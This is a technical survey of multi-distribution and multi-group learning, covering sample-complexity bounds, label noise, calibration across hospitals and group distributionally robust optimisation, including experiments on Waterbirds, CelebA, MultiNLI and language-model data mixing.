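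Rounding can also work when hospitals disagree, if no image is frequent at any of them, because the changes from rounding then cancel out within each hospital. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, trace this idea to a 1951 theorem by Dvoretzky and colleagues about games in which no single input has positive probability. But in the hardness construction, each hospital sees only a few kinds of case, so every kind is frequent. Conflicting criteria are therefore less of a problem for raw scans, which almost never repeat exactly, than for a short questionnaire that many patients fill in identically.

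### What remains open

Nobody knows whether a fixed predictor generally needs more samples than a mixture when computing time is unlimited. Larsen and colleagues left this question open in 2024. Hanashiro and colleagues, reviewing related work in February 2026, cite only the hardness result on derandomising.

| Output | Samples in the running example, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Random mixture | 440,000 |
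| Fixed predictor of any form, label-consistent hospitals | 480,000 |
| Fixed predictor of any form, general case | between 440,000 and 40 million |
| Fixed member of the class | 40 million |

Noarov and Roth (2026) study multicalibration, a related problem in which predicted probabilities must match the observed frequencies within each of many groups. They show that a fixed predictor needs no more samples than a randomised one, up to logarithmic factors. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies another related problem, competing with the best member of a class on every group, and shows that a fixed predictor also achieves the optimal rate there if a computer can put the inputs in order. In both problems the groups are parts of one population, so the way an input is labelled cannot differ between groups.

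A fixed predictor can need more samples than a randomised one even in a single population. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a weaker form of multicalibration, in which the probabilities must match the frequencies only overall, while the prediction errors must be nearly uncorrelated with membership of each group. For a moderate number of groups, randomised predictors need about 1/ε^(5/2) samples and fixed ones about 1/ε^(8/3), however much computation the learner uses. The ratio of the two sample sizes is only 1.6 at ε = 0.05, but it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Calibration is a different requirement from a low error rate, so neither result answers the question for multi-distribution learning.

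### Shipping one model

A developer who trains a mixture of predictors but deploys a single draw from it loses the guarantee. Testing the drawn predictor at every hospital can reveal a failure, but drawing again may not help, because in the example with k predictors every one of them fails at some hospital.

Drawing a new predictor for each use preserves the guarantee, and is acceptable when there are many separate uses and only the number of errors at each hospital matters. With an expected error of 1%, a hospital with 10,000 patients can expect about 100 mistakes, give or take 10. Redrawing is harder to defend when people are entitled to equal treatment or an inspector has to reproduce a decision. Noarov and Roth object that randomness complicates auditing and that two identical people can receive different predictions by chance. Recording each draw would make decisions reproducible, but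 it would not remove the unequal treatment.

Fresh draws are also risky when users can try again. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer to a particular request, someone who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rounding prevents this when the request is repeated exactly, but changing one pixel or one word produces a new hash value, which is effectively a new draw. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier derandomisation method that typically gave similar individuals very different predictions, and warns that people may alter their data to get the outcome they want.

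Both approaches require the developer to keep the whole mixture, which in the running example is about 1,800 predictors, ignoring constants, with the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. This may be practical for small decision rules, but storage alone could make it impractical for large neural networks. A developer who can deploy only a single predictor from the class has to plan for the dk/ε² rate, unless the problem has structure that the worst case lacks.

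## Each distribution's own best error, label noise and the cost of checking

Every guarantee so far allows the same error, OPT + ε, at every hospital. Suppose the scans at one hospital are so poor that no predictor in the class errs on fewer than 40% of its patients. Then OPT is at least 0.4. With ε = 0.05, the learner may output a predictor that also errs on 45% of patients at each of the other 99 hospitals, even if an error of 3% is achievable at those hospitals.

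The min-max objective can even favour such a predictor. In the following example, hospital A has poor scans and hospital B has good ones.

| | Error at A | Error at B | Worst error | Worst excess over a hospital's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Predictor 2's error is two percentage points higher than predictor 1's at hospital A and 35 points lower at hospital B, but only the worst error counts, so predictor 1 ranks higher. More data make matters worse because they allow a smaller ε. Both predictors meet the guarantee at ε = 0.05, but predictor 2 no longer does once ε is below 0.02. In the game between learner and adversary, A is the worst hospital for both predictors, so the adversary shifts its weight to A and the learner sees almost no patients from B.

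*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* warns that a single outlier can dominate the maximum in this way, and proposes minimising the average of the several largest errors instead. With 99 hospitals like B, the average error over the ten worst would be 0.38 for predictor 1 and 0.07 for predictor 2.

### Measuring from each hospital's own best

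A more direct remedy is to subtract the unavoidable error before taking the maximum. Let optᵢ be the smallest error that any predictor in H has on Dᵢ. Minimax excess risk, an objective that Agarwal and Zhang proposed in 2022, is

min over h in H of the largest errᵢ(h) − optᵢ.

It selects predictor 2 in the table. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, optimise it in two stages. They first estimate each optᵢ by training a separate model for every group, then run group DRO with these estimates subtracted from the losses. When the losses are convex, this takes nearly the same computation time as ordinary group DRO. But for a general class, the straightforward approach needs as many samples as min-max ERM, which is 40 million in the running example.

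This objective still depends on how well one predictor can do on all the distributions. The two hospitals' criteria disagree on 60% of the same scans, so any shared predictor has an error of at least 0.3 at one of them, even though each hospital's own best error is 0.

Multi-group agnostic learning, which Rothblum and Yona (2021) formalised in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, leaves no such slack. It starts from a single population and a collection G of groups, each defined by the input, such as patients over 60 or scans from an old machine. The groups may overlap. If err(f | g) is the error rate of f among the members of g, the learner must find a predictor f with

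err(f | g) ≤ (smallest err(h | g) of any h in H) + ε for every group g in G.

The best h usually differs from group to group, so f generally has to come from outside H. If the groups are disjoint, f can apply the best predictor for each patient's group. Overlapping groups are harder to handle because their best predictors may disagree on a patient who belongs to both, such as one over 60 whose scan came from the old machine.

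### When all the aims are compatible

When the groups belong to one population and the aims concern error rates, some predictor always meets all the aims at once. Patients with the same input x have the same probability of being ill whichever group we consider, so a predictor that gives every x its more likely label is at least as good as any member of H on every group. The same is true for label-consistent hospitals. If hospitals use conflicting criteria, however, no predictor can meet all the aims unless its input identifies the hospital that sent the scan.

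Other losses can create conflicts even within one population. Rothblum and Yona give an example in which the loss penalises both errors and different predictions for similar people. Two groups S and T overlap. The members of S outside T are healthy and those in the overlap are ill, but the similarity measure counts the healthy and ill members of S as alike. The best predictor for T labels the overlap ill. In S, the penalty for different predictions outweighs the gain in accuracy, so the best predictor for S labels everyone healthy, including the overlap, and no single predictor is best for both groups.

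Rothblum and Yona characterise the losses for which this cannot happen, assuming each individual has a unique best prediction. The aims are always compatible exactly when one can build an optimal predictor person by person, using only each person's features and probability of having label 1. If a loss lacks this property, the aims conflict when the groups are the whole population and each individual alone, because the best predictor for the whole population is then suboptimal for some individual.

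They also point out that the guarantee is only as good as the choice of G and H. Someone who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or choose an H in which every predictor is bad for that group.

### The price of a guarantee for every group

Multi-group learning draws its samples from the whole population, so the number needed depends on γ, the smallest group's share of that population. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) reports that Rothblum and Yona's original bound grows as 1/(ε⁸δ⁴γ), and gives two algorithms that need fewer samples.

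The first builds a list of rules. It starts with the ERM predictor for the whole population and looks for a group g and a predictor h such that h beats the current list on g by at least ε. If it finds such a pair, it puts the rule "if the patient is in g, use h" at the front of the list. Each new rule lowers the overall error by at least γε, so the list has at most about 1/(γε) rules. A list of that length has about 1/(γε) times the complexity of a single predictor. The smallest group must therefore supply about ln(|H||G|)/(γε³) samples, and the whole population 1/γ times as many:

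ln(|H||G|)/(ε³γ²).

The second algorithm uses a variant of Hedge with "sleeping experts". Every pair (h, g) is an expert that predicts with h for patients in g and sleeps for everyone else. The regret against an expert counts only the patients for whom it is awake. If a group has m patients in the sample, the regret against each of its experts is at most of order √(m·ln(|H||G|)), so the excess error per patient falls below ε once m is of order ln(|H||G|)/ε². The total is about

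ln(|H||G|)/(ε²γ).

The output is a randomised predictor. It mixes only the experts that are awake for a given patient, so the mixture can change from patient to patient, unlike the one from the game against the worst hospital.

If ln|H| is about d = 1,000 and there are 100 disjoint groups, each with 1% of the population, the second algorithm needs about 40 million samples, the same as learning every group separately, and the rule list needs 80 billion. If the 100 groups overlap and each covers half of the population, the figures fall to 800,000 and 32 million. Overlap saves samples because one patient counts towards every group that contains the patient. The number of groups itself affects the figures only through a logarithm. An obvious alternative is to divide the population into regions whose members belong to exactly the same groups and learn each region separately. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues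 (2026) show in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this method does badly when there are many groups.

The number of samples needed drops by a factor of 1/ε in the group-realizable case, where each group has a perfect predictor in H, possibly a different one for each group. The hundred disjoint groups then need about 2 million samples. Tosh and Hsu also propose a simpler method for this case, which runs ERM on each group and predicts for each patient by a vote among the predictors of all groups that contain that patient. Their proof that this method reaches the same rate seems to undercount the possible votes. It uses |G|·|H|, but assigning one of |H| predictors to each of |G| groups gives |H|^|G|.

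Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) extend the fast rate to infinitely many groups in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, if the collection of groups has finite VC dimension, but they show that their method is computationally intractable. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) obtained the tightest bounds so far in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*. For a group fixed before the sample is drawn, the expected share of the population that is in the group and gets a wrong prediction is at most d/n. If the guarantee must hold for all groups at once, so that an opponent could pick the group after seeing the sample, a further term of order log n/n is unavoidable in general.

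### Predicted risks that mean different things

Many medical models output a probability of illness, which a doctor then uses to make a decision. Such a model is calibrated at a hospital if about 20% of the patients there with a predicted risk of 20% are ill, and likewise for every other predicted risk. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) finds that the min-max objective can worsen calibration at the easier hospitals.

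Verma and colleagues consider losses for which the true probability is always the best prediction, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The expected loss at a hospital is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which is lower the better the predictions separate ill patients from healthy ones. They allow any predictor and assume that the distributions are known exactly, so more data would not change their results. Under these conditions, the min-max predictor outputs the true probabilities of the least predictable distribution, which may be a mixture of several hospitals. Its calibration error at any other hospital is at most the difference between the unavoidable loss of the least predictable distribution and that of the hospital.

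For example, suppose every patient at hospital A has a 50% risk, every patient at hospital B has a 10% risk, and nothing in the data distinguishes the patients. The min-max predictor outputs 50% for everyone and has a squared loss of 0.25 at both hospitals. All of this loss is unavoidable at A, but at B only 0.09 is unavoidable and the other 0.16 is calibration error, as large as the bound allows. If doctors at B order an expensive test whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30%, they will order it for every patient, although each patient's risk is only 10%.

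Verma and colleagues conclude that the worst-case guarantee extends only to decisions whose losses are consistent with the loss used in training. Correcting the predictions separately for each hospital would help, but requires knowing which hospital a patient comes from. They call the trade-off fundamental, unlike in a single population, where multicalibration can remove such disparities. The conflict arises only if the same input carries different risks at different hospitals. If the hospitals are label-consistent, a predictor that outputs the true risk for each input is calibrated at all of them.

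### Noisy labels and a shared best predictor

Matching each hospital's own best error seems easier if the hospitals agree on the right answers and differ only in how noisy their labels are. Hanashiro and colleagues study this case. They assume that some f* in H gives the more likely label for every patient at every hospital, and that a recorded label differs from f* with probability at most η < 1/2. Under random classification noise, this probability is the same for all patients at a hospital, for example because a clerk mistypes a quarter of the diagnoses at random. Under Massart noise, it may vary between patients up to η, for example because doctors misread difficult scans more often.

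A single noisy distribution takes about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) samples, or d/ε if we treat η as a constant. This is the realizable rate, even though the best predictor, f*, makes many mistakes. Wherever f* and a rival predictor agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel when we compare their errors. With η = 1/4, a rival with error 0.05 higher than f*'s must disagree with it on 10% of patients. Among 200 patients, they disagree on about 20, and f* matches the recorded label on about 15 of those. So a sample of order 1/ε is enough to tell the two apart.

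One might therefore hope to learn all k distributions with (d + k)/ε samples. But Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, with constant noise, the number needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε).

In the running example this is 60,000, compared with the 22,000 one might hope for. The algorithm is personalised and follows the halving scheme from the realizable case. Learning needs no more samples than it does without noise, but testing does. With noise of 25%, a test has to distinguish an error of 25% from one of 30%, which takes on the order of 1/ε² = 400 patients per hospital.

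| | Learning | Checking 100 hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | d/ε = 20,000 | k/ε = 2,000 | 22,000 |
| Constant label noise | d/ε = 20,000 | k/ε² = 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Agnostic | d/ε² = 400,000 | k/ε² = 40,000 | 440,000 |

Checking takes the same number of samples in the agnostic case, but learning there takes far more. With label noise, checking takes more samples than learning, and with a thousand hospitals it would take 400,000 of the 420,000 samples.

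The penalty also depends on the amount of noise. If the noise rate η is the same everywhere, the upper bound is d/(ε(1 − 2η)) + k(ε + η)/ε², which is only about 22,800 for η = 0.01. The algorithm can also compete with the largest of the hospitals' own best errors without knowing it in advance. It first tests against a target of 0, then raises the target in steps of ε/2, adding patients to the same samples each time, until at least half of the remaining hospitals pass.

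The minimum in the formula reflects a second option, learning each hospital separately from dk/ε samples. That requires 2 million samples here, but it is the better choice once ε is below about 1/d = 0.001. Below that, sharing data between hospitals reduces the sample size by at most logarithmic factors.

### Why a learner cannot skip the checks

Hanashiro and colleagues define a problem they call structured hypothesis testing to prove that a personalised learner must verify its predictors, even though it is only required to output good ones. The tester is given the class H, a fixed predictor f, and samples from one distribution with random classification noise of exactly 1/4. It is not given f*. It must output yes if the error of f is at most 1/4 + ε/12 and no if the error is at least 1/4 + ε.

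The tester can use two natural methods. It can count the mistakes of f, which takes about 1/ε² samples. Or it can learn a good approximation to f* from about d/ε samples and compare f with that approximation, which takes only about 1/ε more. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no tester can do better than whichever method needs fewer samples.

The hard case, adapted to ε = 0.05, has 100 equally common kinds of patient. Either f* classifies every kind as healthy, or it classifies ten randomly chosen kinds as ill. The tester has to judge the predictor that classifies everyone as healthy, whose error is 0.25 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. With far fewer than 400 patients, the tester has too few of each kind to identify the ten exceptions, and the overall share of ill labels is too close to 25% in both cases to distinguish the two.

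With k hospitals, each has its own separate kinds of patient, and f* calls everyone healthy except possibly some patients at one hospital. The tester doesn't know which hospital that might be and has to check them all, so testing takes k times as many samples. The VC dimension does not grow with k, because no predictor in the class makes exceptions at more than one hospital.

The last step turns any multi-distribution learner into a tester. Given a candidate predictor for each hospital, the tester runs the learner with a target of ε/48 to get a nearly optimal predictor for each, then compares it with the candidate on about 1/ε new patients per hospital. The comparison needs few samples because mistakes common to both predictors cancel, as they do in learning. For a hundred hospitals, it adds about 2,000 samples, constants aside. If learning took much less than k/ε² samples, the combined procedure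 would test all the hospitals with fewer samples than the lower bound for testing.

The theorem requires both d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so it does not strictly apply to the running example. The figure of 60,000 only illustrates how the bound scales.

### When a hospital's own optimum is unknown

So far the learner has competed either with a known noise level or with the largest of the hospitals' own best errors. The strictest aim is to come within ε of each hospital's own best error when the learner doesn't know any of them. With Massart noise, this adds a term of at least order

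k√d/ε.

In the running example, the term is about 63,000, which brings the lower bound to about 123,000. The best upper bound, 2 million, comes from learning each hospital separately, and Hanashiro and colleagues leave open where the true number lies. The theorem requires d to be at least 70 billion, so these figures too show only the scaling.

In the proof, each hospital has one common kind of patient and d rare kinds, and the rare kinds together make up a share ε of its patients. In one scenario, 46.5% of the labels are "ill" for every kind, so calling everyone healthy is optimal. In the other, the share of ill labels varies between the rare kinds and exceeds half for some of them, but the average is still 46.5%. The learner needs repeated observations of the same rare kind to tell the scenarios apart, because a single label is equally likely to be "ill" in both. As in the birthday problem,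 the first repeat among 1,000 rare kinds typically takes a few dozen patients of those kinds, on the order of √1,000 ≈ 32. Since only one patient in 20 belongs to a rare kind, this means about 640 patients per hospital.

The construction needs noise that varies between patients, so it does not apply to random classification noise. The two kinds of noise lead to almost the same sample sizes for a single distribution, but not for several distributions under this strict benchmark.

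The upper bounds of Hanashiro and colleagues apply only to personalised learning. Their lower bounds also apply to centralised learning, where all distributions share a single predictor, because this is at least as hard. It is not known whether a centralised learner can match the 60,000 samples. It can use the general agnostic algorithm, which ignores the noise's structure and produces a randomised predictor from about 440,000 samples.

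### Shared samples and large gaps

Sun and colleagues find that multi-group learning needs no separate samples for checking. If H contains a predictor that gives every member of a group the more likely label, and the noise in the group is bounded, a sleeping-experts algorithm with a sharper regret bound needs about ln(|H||G|)/(εγ) samples for that group. The algorithm does not require a list of the groups that meet these conditions, and the slower rate still applies to the others.

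This is compatible with the lower bound for separate hospitals. For a hundred disjoint groups of equal size, the formula gives 2 million patients, the number needed to learn each group separately. For a hundred groups that each cover half the population, it gives 40,000, because each patient helps to check about fifty groups. When hospitals see entirely different cases, a patient from one doesn't help with the others.

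Sun and colleagues show that the faster rate is also possible without bounded noise if, in every region whose members belong to exactly the same groups, every other predictor is worse than the group's best by a fixed gap. If this gap exists only on average over each group, the slower rate can be unavoidable.

The number of samples needed from each distribution also depends on the gaps between predictors' errors. The lower bounds in multi-distribution learning use predictors whose errors differ by only about ε, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a predictor's error at some hospital is 0.2 higher than the best predictor's, about 1/0.2² = 25 patients from that hospital are enough to distinguish the two, compared with 400 for a gap of 0.05. Hanashiro and Jaillet study such distribution-dependent rates in *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023). A developer cannot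 calculate this sample size from d, k and ε alone, because it depends on gaps that are unknown before sampling begins.

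## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO applies the worst-hospital objective to models with adjustable numerical parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. It belongs to a family of methods that minimise the largest expected loss over a set of distributions the model might face. These methods differ mainly in how they choose that set.

One common choice of set is every distribution within some distance of the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) object that a large set of this kind makes a model too pessimistic, because it includes implausible distributions. The adversary can reweight individual patients, so it could choose a hypothetical hospital where almost every scan is mislabelled. With a very small set, the method does little more than ordinary regularisation, which keeps a model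 from fitting its training data too closely.

Group DRO instead allows every mixture of k known groups. The adversary can change the proportions of the groups but not the patients within a group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so no mixture is worse than the worst group. The objective is the same min-max as before. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model does not use one.

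### Convex losses

The game for finite classes kept a weight for every predictor, which is impossible when the parameters are continuous. If the loss is convex, gradient updates to the parameters can replace these weights. A loss is convex if its value at the average of any two parameter settings is at most the average of its values at those settings. The error rate is not convex because it jumps whenever a prediction flips, so the theory uses a substitute such as the logistic loss, which grows as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The guarantees apply to this substitute loss rather than to the error rate.

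Let w be the vector of parameters, ℓ(w; z) the loss on patient z, and Rᵢ(w) the expected loss at hospital i. The problem is

min over w, max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ·Rᵢ(w),

where the weights q are nonnegative and add up to 1. It is called a saddle-point problem because its solution is a minimum in one direction and a maximum in the other. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* solves it by stochastic mirror descent. In its basic form, one step works as follows.

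1. Draw one patient zᵢ from every hospital and compute the loss and its gradient for each.
2. Replace w by w − η·Σᵢ qᵢ·∇ℓ(w; zᵢ). If the result lies outside the permitted range, move it to the nearest point inside.
3. Multiply each qᵢ by e^(η′·ℓ(w; zᵢ)), using the losses from before the move, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

For example, if two hospitals have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.7, a step with η′ = 1 changes the weights to about 0.38 and 0.62. The second hospital then has more influence on the next gradient.

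The additive update of w and the multiplicative update of q follow the same rule. Each player uses its gradient to choose a direction that improves its objective, with a penalty for moving far from its current position. Using the squared distance as the penalty gives an ordinary gradient step for w, and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives Hedge for q.

After T steps, the learner outputs the average of the T parameter vectors. Because the loss is convex, this average has a loss at every hospital no higher than the expected loss of a vector drawn at random from the T. The learner therefore gets a single fixed predictor and doesn't need to store or derandomise a mixture.

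The number of samples depends on two quantities besides k and ε. D is the greatest length that w may have, and G is the greatest length of the gradient for a single patient, so G measures how quickly the loss can change with the parameters. Their product takes over the role of the VC dimension, and the number of parameters does not appear. To get the best rate, the learner draws one hospital per step according to q, uses one patient from it for both updates, and updates q with a bandit algorithm. The learner's regret per step is then of order GD/√T and the adversary's is of order √(k·ln k/T). Both are small once T is of order

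(G²D² + k·ln k)/ε².

*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) cites a lower bound of order (G²D² + k)/ε², so no algorithm can improve on this rate in general by more than a factor of ln k. The table gives the sample sizes for the running example, omitting constants but keeping ln k, with G²D² = 1,000 in place of d.

| How the learner samples at each step | Bound on the number of samples | Running example |
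|---|---|---|
| One hospital, chosen uniformly at random | k²(G²D² + ln k)/ε² | 4 billion |
| Every hospital | k(G²D² + ln k)/ε² | 40 million |
| One hospital, chosen according to q | (G²D² + k·ln k)/ε² | 584,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | (G²D² + k)/ε² | 440,000 |

The first row gives the bound that Sagawa and colleagues proved for their algorithm. The algorithm picks hospitals uniformly and multiplies each estimate by k to correct for the uniform sampling. The corrected estimates can be k times as large as the true values, and the bound grows with the square of the estimates' size.

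### When few groups matter at once

The lower bound relies on groups whose losses are almost equal for every choice of parameters w. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is rare in practice and study problems with larger gaps. They call a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every w, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses each exceed the loss of every group outside the set by at least λ. The worst group must be in this set, so the adversary can ignore the rest at that step.

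Their algorithm first draws enough patients from every hospital to recognise gaps of size λ. At each step it uses these patients to find the hospitals with high losses, and the adversary chooses only among them. The set of active hospitals changes with w, so the adversary uses a bandit version of sleeping experts. Up to logarithms, the total is

k·p/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²,

where p is the number of parameters. Suppose that p = 10, G²D² = 10, and for every w only five of the hundred hospitals stand out, by at least 0.2. With ε = 0.01, this comes to 175,000 samples instead of 1.1 million. With ε = 0.05, it is 31,000 instead of 44,000, because the first term is then most of the total. With many parameters, the first term can cancel the saving altogether.

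A developer would not normally know λ. Nguyen and colleagues show that an algorithm can adapt to the best value with a bound that is worse by a logarithmic factor, though the fully adaptive version is too slow to run on large problems. In their experiments on real data, the gaps existed near the best parameters, a weaker condition than the theorem assumes.

### Fixed data sets

So far the learner could draw unlimited new patients from any hospital, but developers more often have a fixed data set with groups of unequal size. For this case, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* gives an algorithm that uses larger batches from larger groups at each step. With suitable weights on the groups' losses, the excess loss in a group of nᵢ examples is of order 1/n_min + 1/√nᵢ, up to logarithmic factors, where n_min is the size of the smallest group.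 If the smallest group has 100 examples, its excess loss is of order 0.11, and that of a group with 10,000 examples is of order 0.02. A small group's size therefore weakens the guarantee for that group much more than for the others.

An algorithm can also pass over the same data repeatedly to minimise the largest training loss among the groups. Yu and colleagues reduce the computation for convex losses to about k·√(n̄·ln k)/ε gradient evaluations, where n̄ is the average group size. For 100 groups of 4,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this is about 1.4 million evaluations, compared with 4.6 million for stochastic mirror descent. But ε now measures the distance from the best possible training loss, so it doesn't bound the loss on new patients. With neural networks, the difference between training loss and loss on new patients can be very large.

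### Networks that fit every training group

Other researchers had already proposed group DRO for changes in the mix of labels or data sources, but Sagawa and colleagues gave it the form that later work on neural networks adopted. They studied networks with enough capacity to fit all their training data, and tested whether group DRO stops them from relying on misleading cues in three tasks that each contained one.

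- In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Waterbirds usually appear against water.
- In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. Few of the blond celebrities are men.
- In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

Each group combines a label with the presence or absence of the cue, which gives four groups for each image task and six for MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and measured accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

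| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| Standard training, ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard training, group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters, ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping, ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
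| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, although it helped on Waterbirds. Group DRO and average-loss minimisation both reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, so the failures appeared only on new examples. When all the training losses are close to zero, they differ too little between groups to change the group weights much, and a predictor that minimises the average loss also minimises the largest group loss.

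The penalty and early stopping both keep the network from fitting every training example. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the worst group's training accuracy was 35.7% under ERM and 97.5% under group DRO. The restricted network also generalises more evenly across groups, so most of group DRO's advantage carries over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most three percentage points below ERM's.

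Models still generalised worse on small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant, which raises the loss more for smaller groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 2.9 points.

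One could not have predicted the failure of standard training from the convergence theorem in the same paper, because the theorem assumes a convex loss and a fresh example at every step. The network instead trains repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds on land, and after a few passes its loss on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of its loss on other birds. The multi-distribution algorithm of Zhang and colleagues can reuse data, but only because it first draws enough examples for training and true errors to be close for every predictor in the class. A network that could fit 4,795 images under any labelling would have a VC dimension d of at least 4,795. With ε = 0.05, d/ε² would then be at least 1.9 million images.

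This calculation does not explain the results either, because it would give no reason to expect good average accuracy, yet the unregularised ERM networks had average accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. VC bounds are too loose for such networks to guarantee good worst-group accuracy or to identify the groups in which accuracy will be poor.

### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler remedy is to give every group equal weight and run ordinary ERM. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with group DRO on the same three data sets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. They tried 50 random settings for each method and data set, repeated each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. In the table, "reweighting"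 means sampling from the groups equally often, and "subsampling" means discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

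On every data set except MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that use group labels could be due to chance. Subsampling was also seven times faster than group DRO. On Waterbirds it kept only 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each group. Even plain ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the most extensive search by Sagawa and colleagues, so some of group DRO's original advantage may have come from how they tuned ERM.

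Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, which does not require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points for group DRO and 10 for subsampling, averaged over the data sets. A developer therefore needs held-out examples from every group, whichever training method they use.

The main evidence against the objection is group DRO's 8.4-point advantage over the next best method on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues had found a larger advantage there, with group DRO reaching 77.7%, ERM 66.4% and reweighting 64.8%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the data set is unusual because the misleading cue helps with only a small proportion of examples. Negation words, which are the cue, occur in about 7% of examples.

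Equal weights work when a model does badly on some groups because they are small. They don't help when a group is hard for another reason. For example, the patchy predictor had the lowest average error even though every hospital contributed equally. Group DRO adjusts the weights according to each group's loss, so it can respond to both problems.

With convex losses, weighted ERM with some fixed set of group weights always does as well as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. With other losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three possible predictors, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any group weights, one of the other two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so weighted ERM never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show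 that reweighting and group DRO can differ for neural networks.

### Mixing the training data of language models

Language models learn from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and their developers choose how much of each to include. Oren and colleagues applied group DRO to language modelling in 2019. At each step, their algorithm concentrated on the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable in some settings. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi (2023) runs group DRO on each source's loss in excess of a reference model's and averages the source weights over the run. These averages set the proportions of the training data, and a model later trained on this fixed mixture does not inherit a worst-case guarantee.

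*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) separates the sources from the tasks on which the model should do well. Its method gives more weight to the tasks whose loss is falling most slowly, relative to its current level, and then to the sources whose gradients help with those tasks. One experiment used 20 sources, which were clusters of documents grouped by topic, and six question-answering benchmarks as tasks. With 0.7 billion parameters, the model scored 28.6% on its worst benchmark, compared with 28.1% for a model trained on equal shares of every source. With 125 million parameters, the scores were 26.1% and 23.1%. All these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, because the worst benchmarks had four options per question. Average scores improved more clearly, from 48.1% to 49.6% for the larger model and from 40.9% to 44.2% for the smaller one.

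These models are very small by current standards, and tests on larger models have not always measured worst-case performance. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tests a related method on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but reports only average accuracy and calls the experiment preliminary.

### Weights that collapse onto one group

The theoretical guarantee holds even if the group weights vary widely between steps, because the learner outputs the average of its parameters over all steps. Averaging a neural network's parameters has no such guarantee, because its loss is not convex, and developers normally deploy the network from a single late step. If a group's weight has been low for a long time before that step, the network may perform worse on that group.

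*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* finds that noisy losses make DoReMi's weights oscillate. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that when group DRO trains a speech recogniser on several languages, nearly all the weight can stay on one language for long periods. Its remedy includes a smoothed maximum, which spreads the weight more evenly but still gives the worst language one of the two largest weights.

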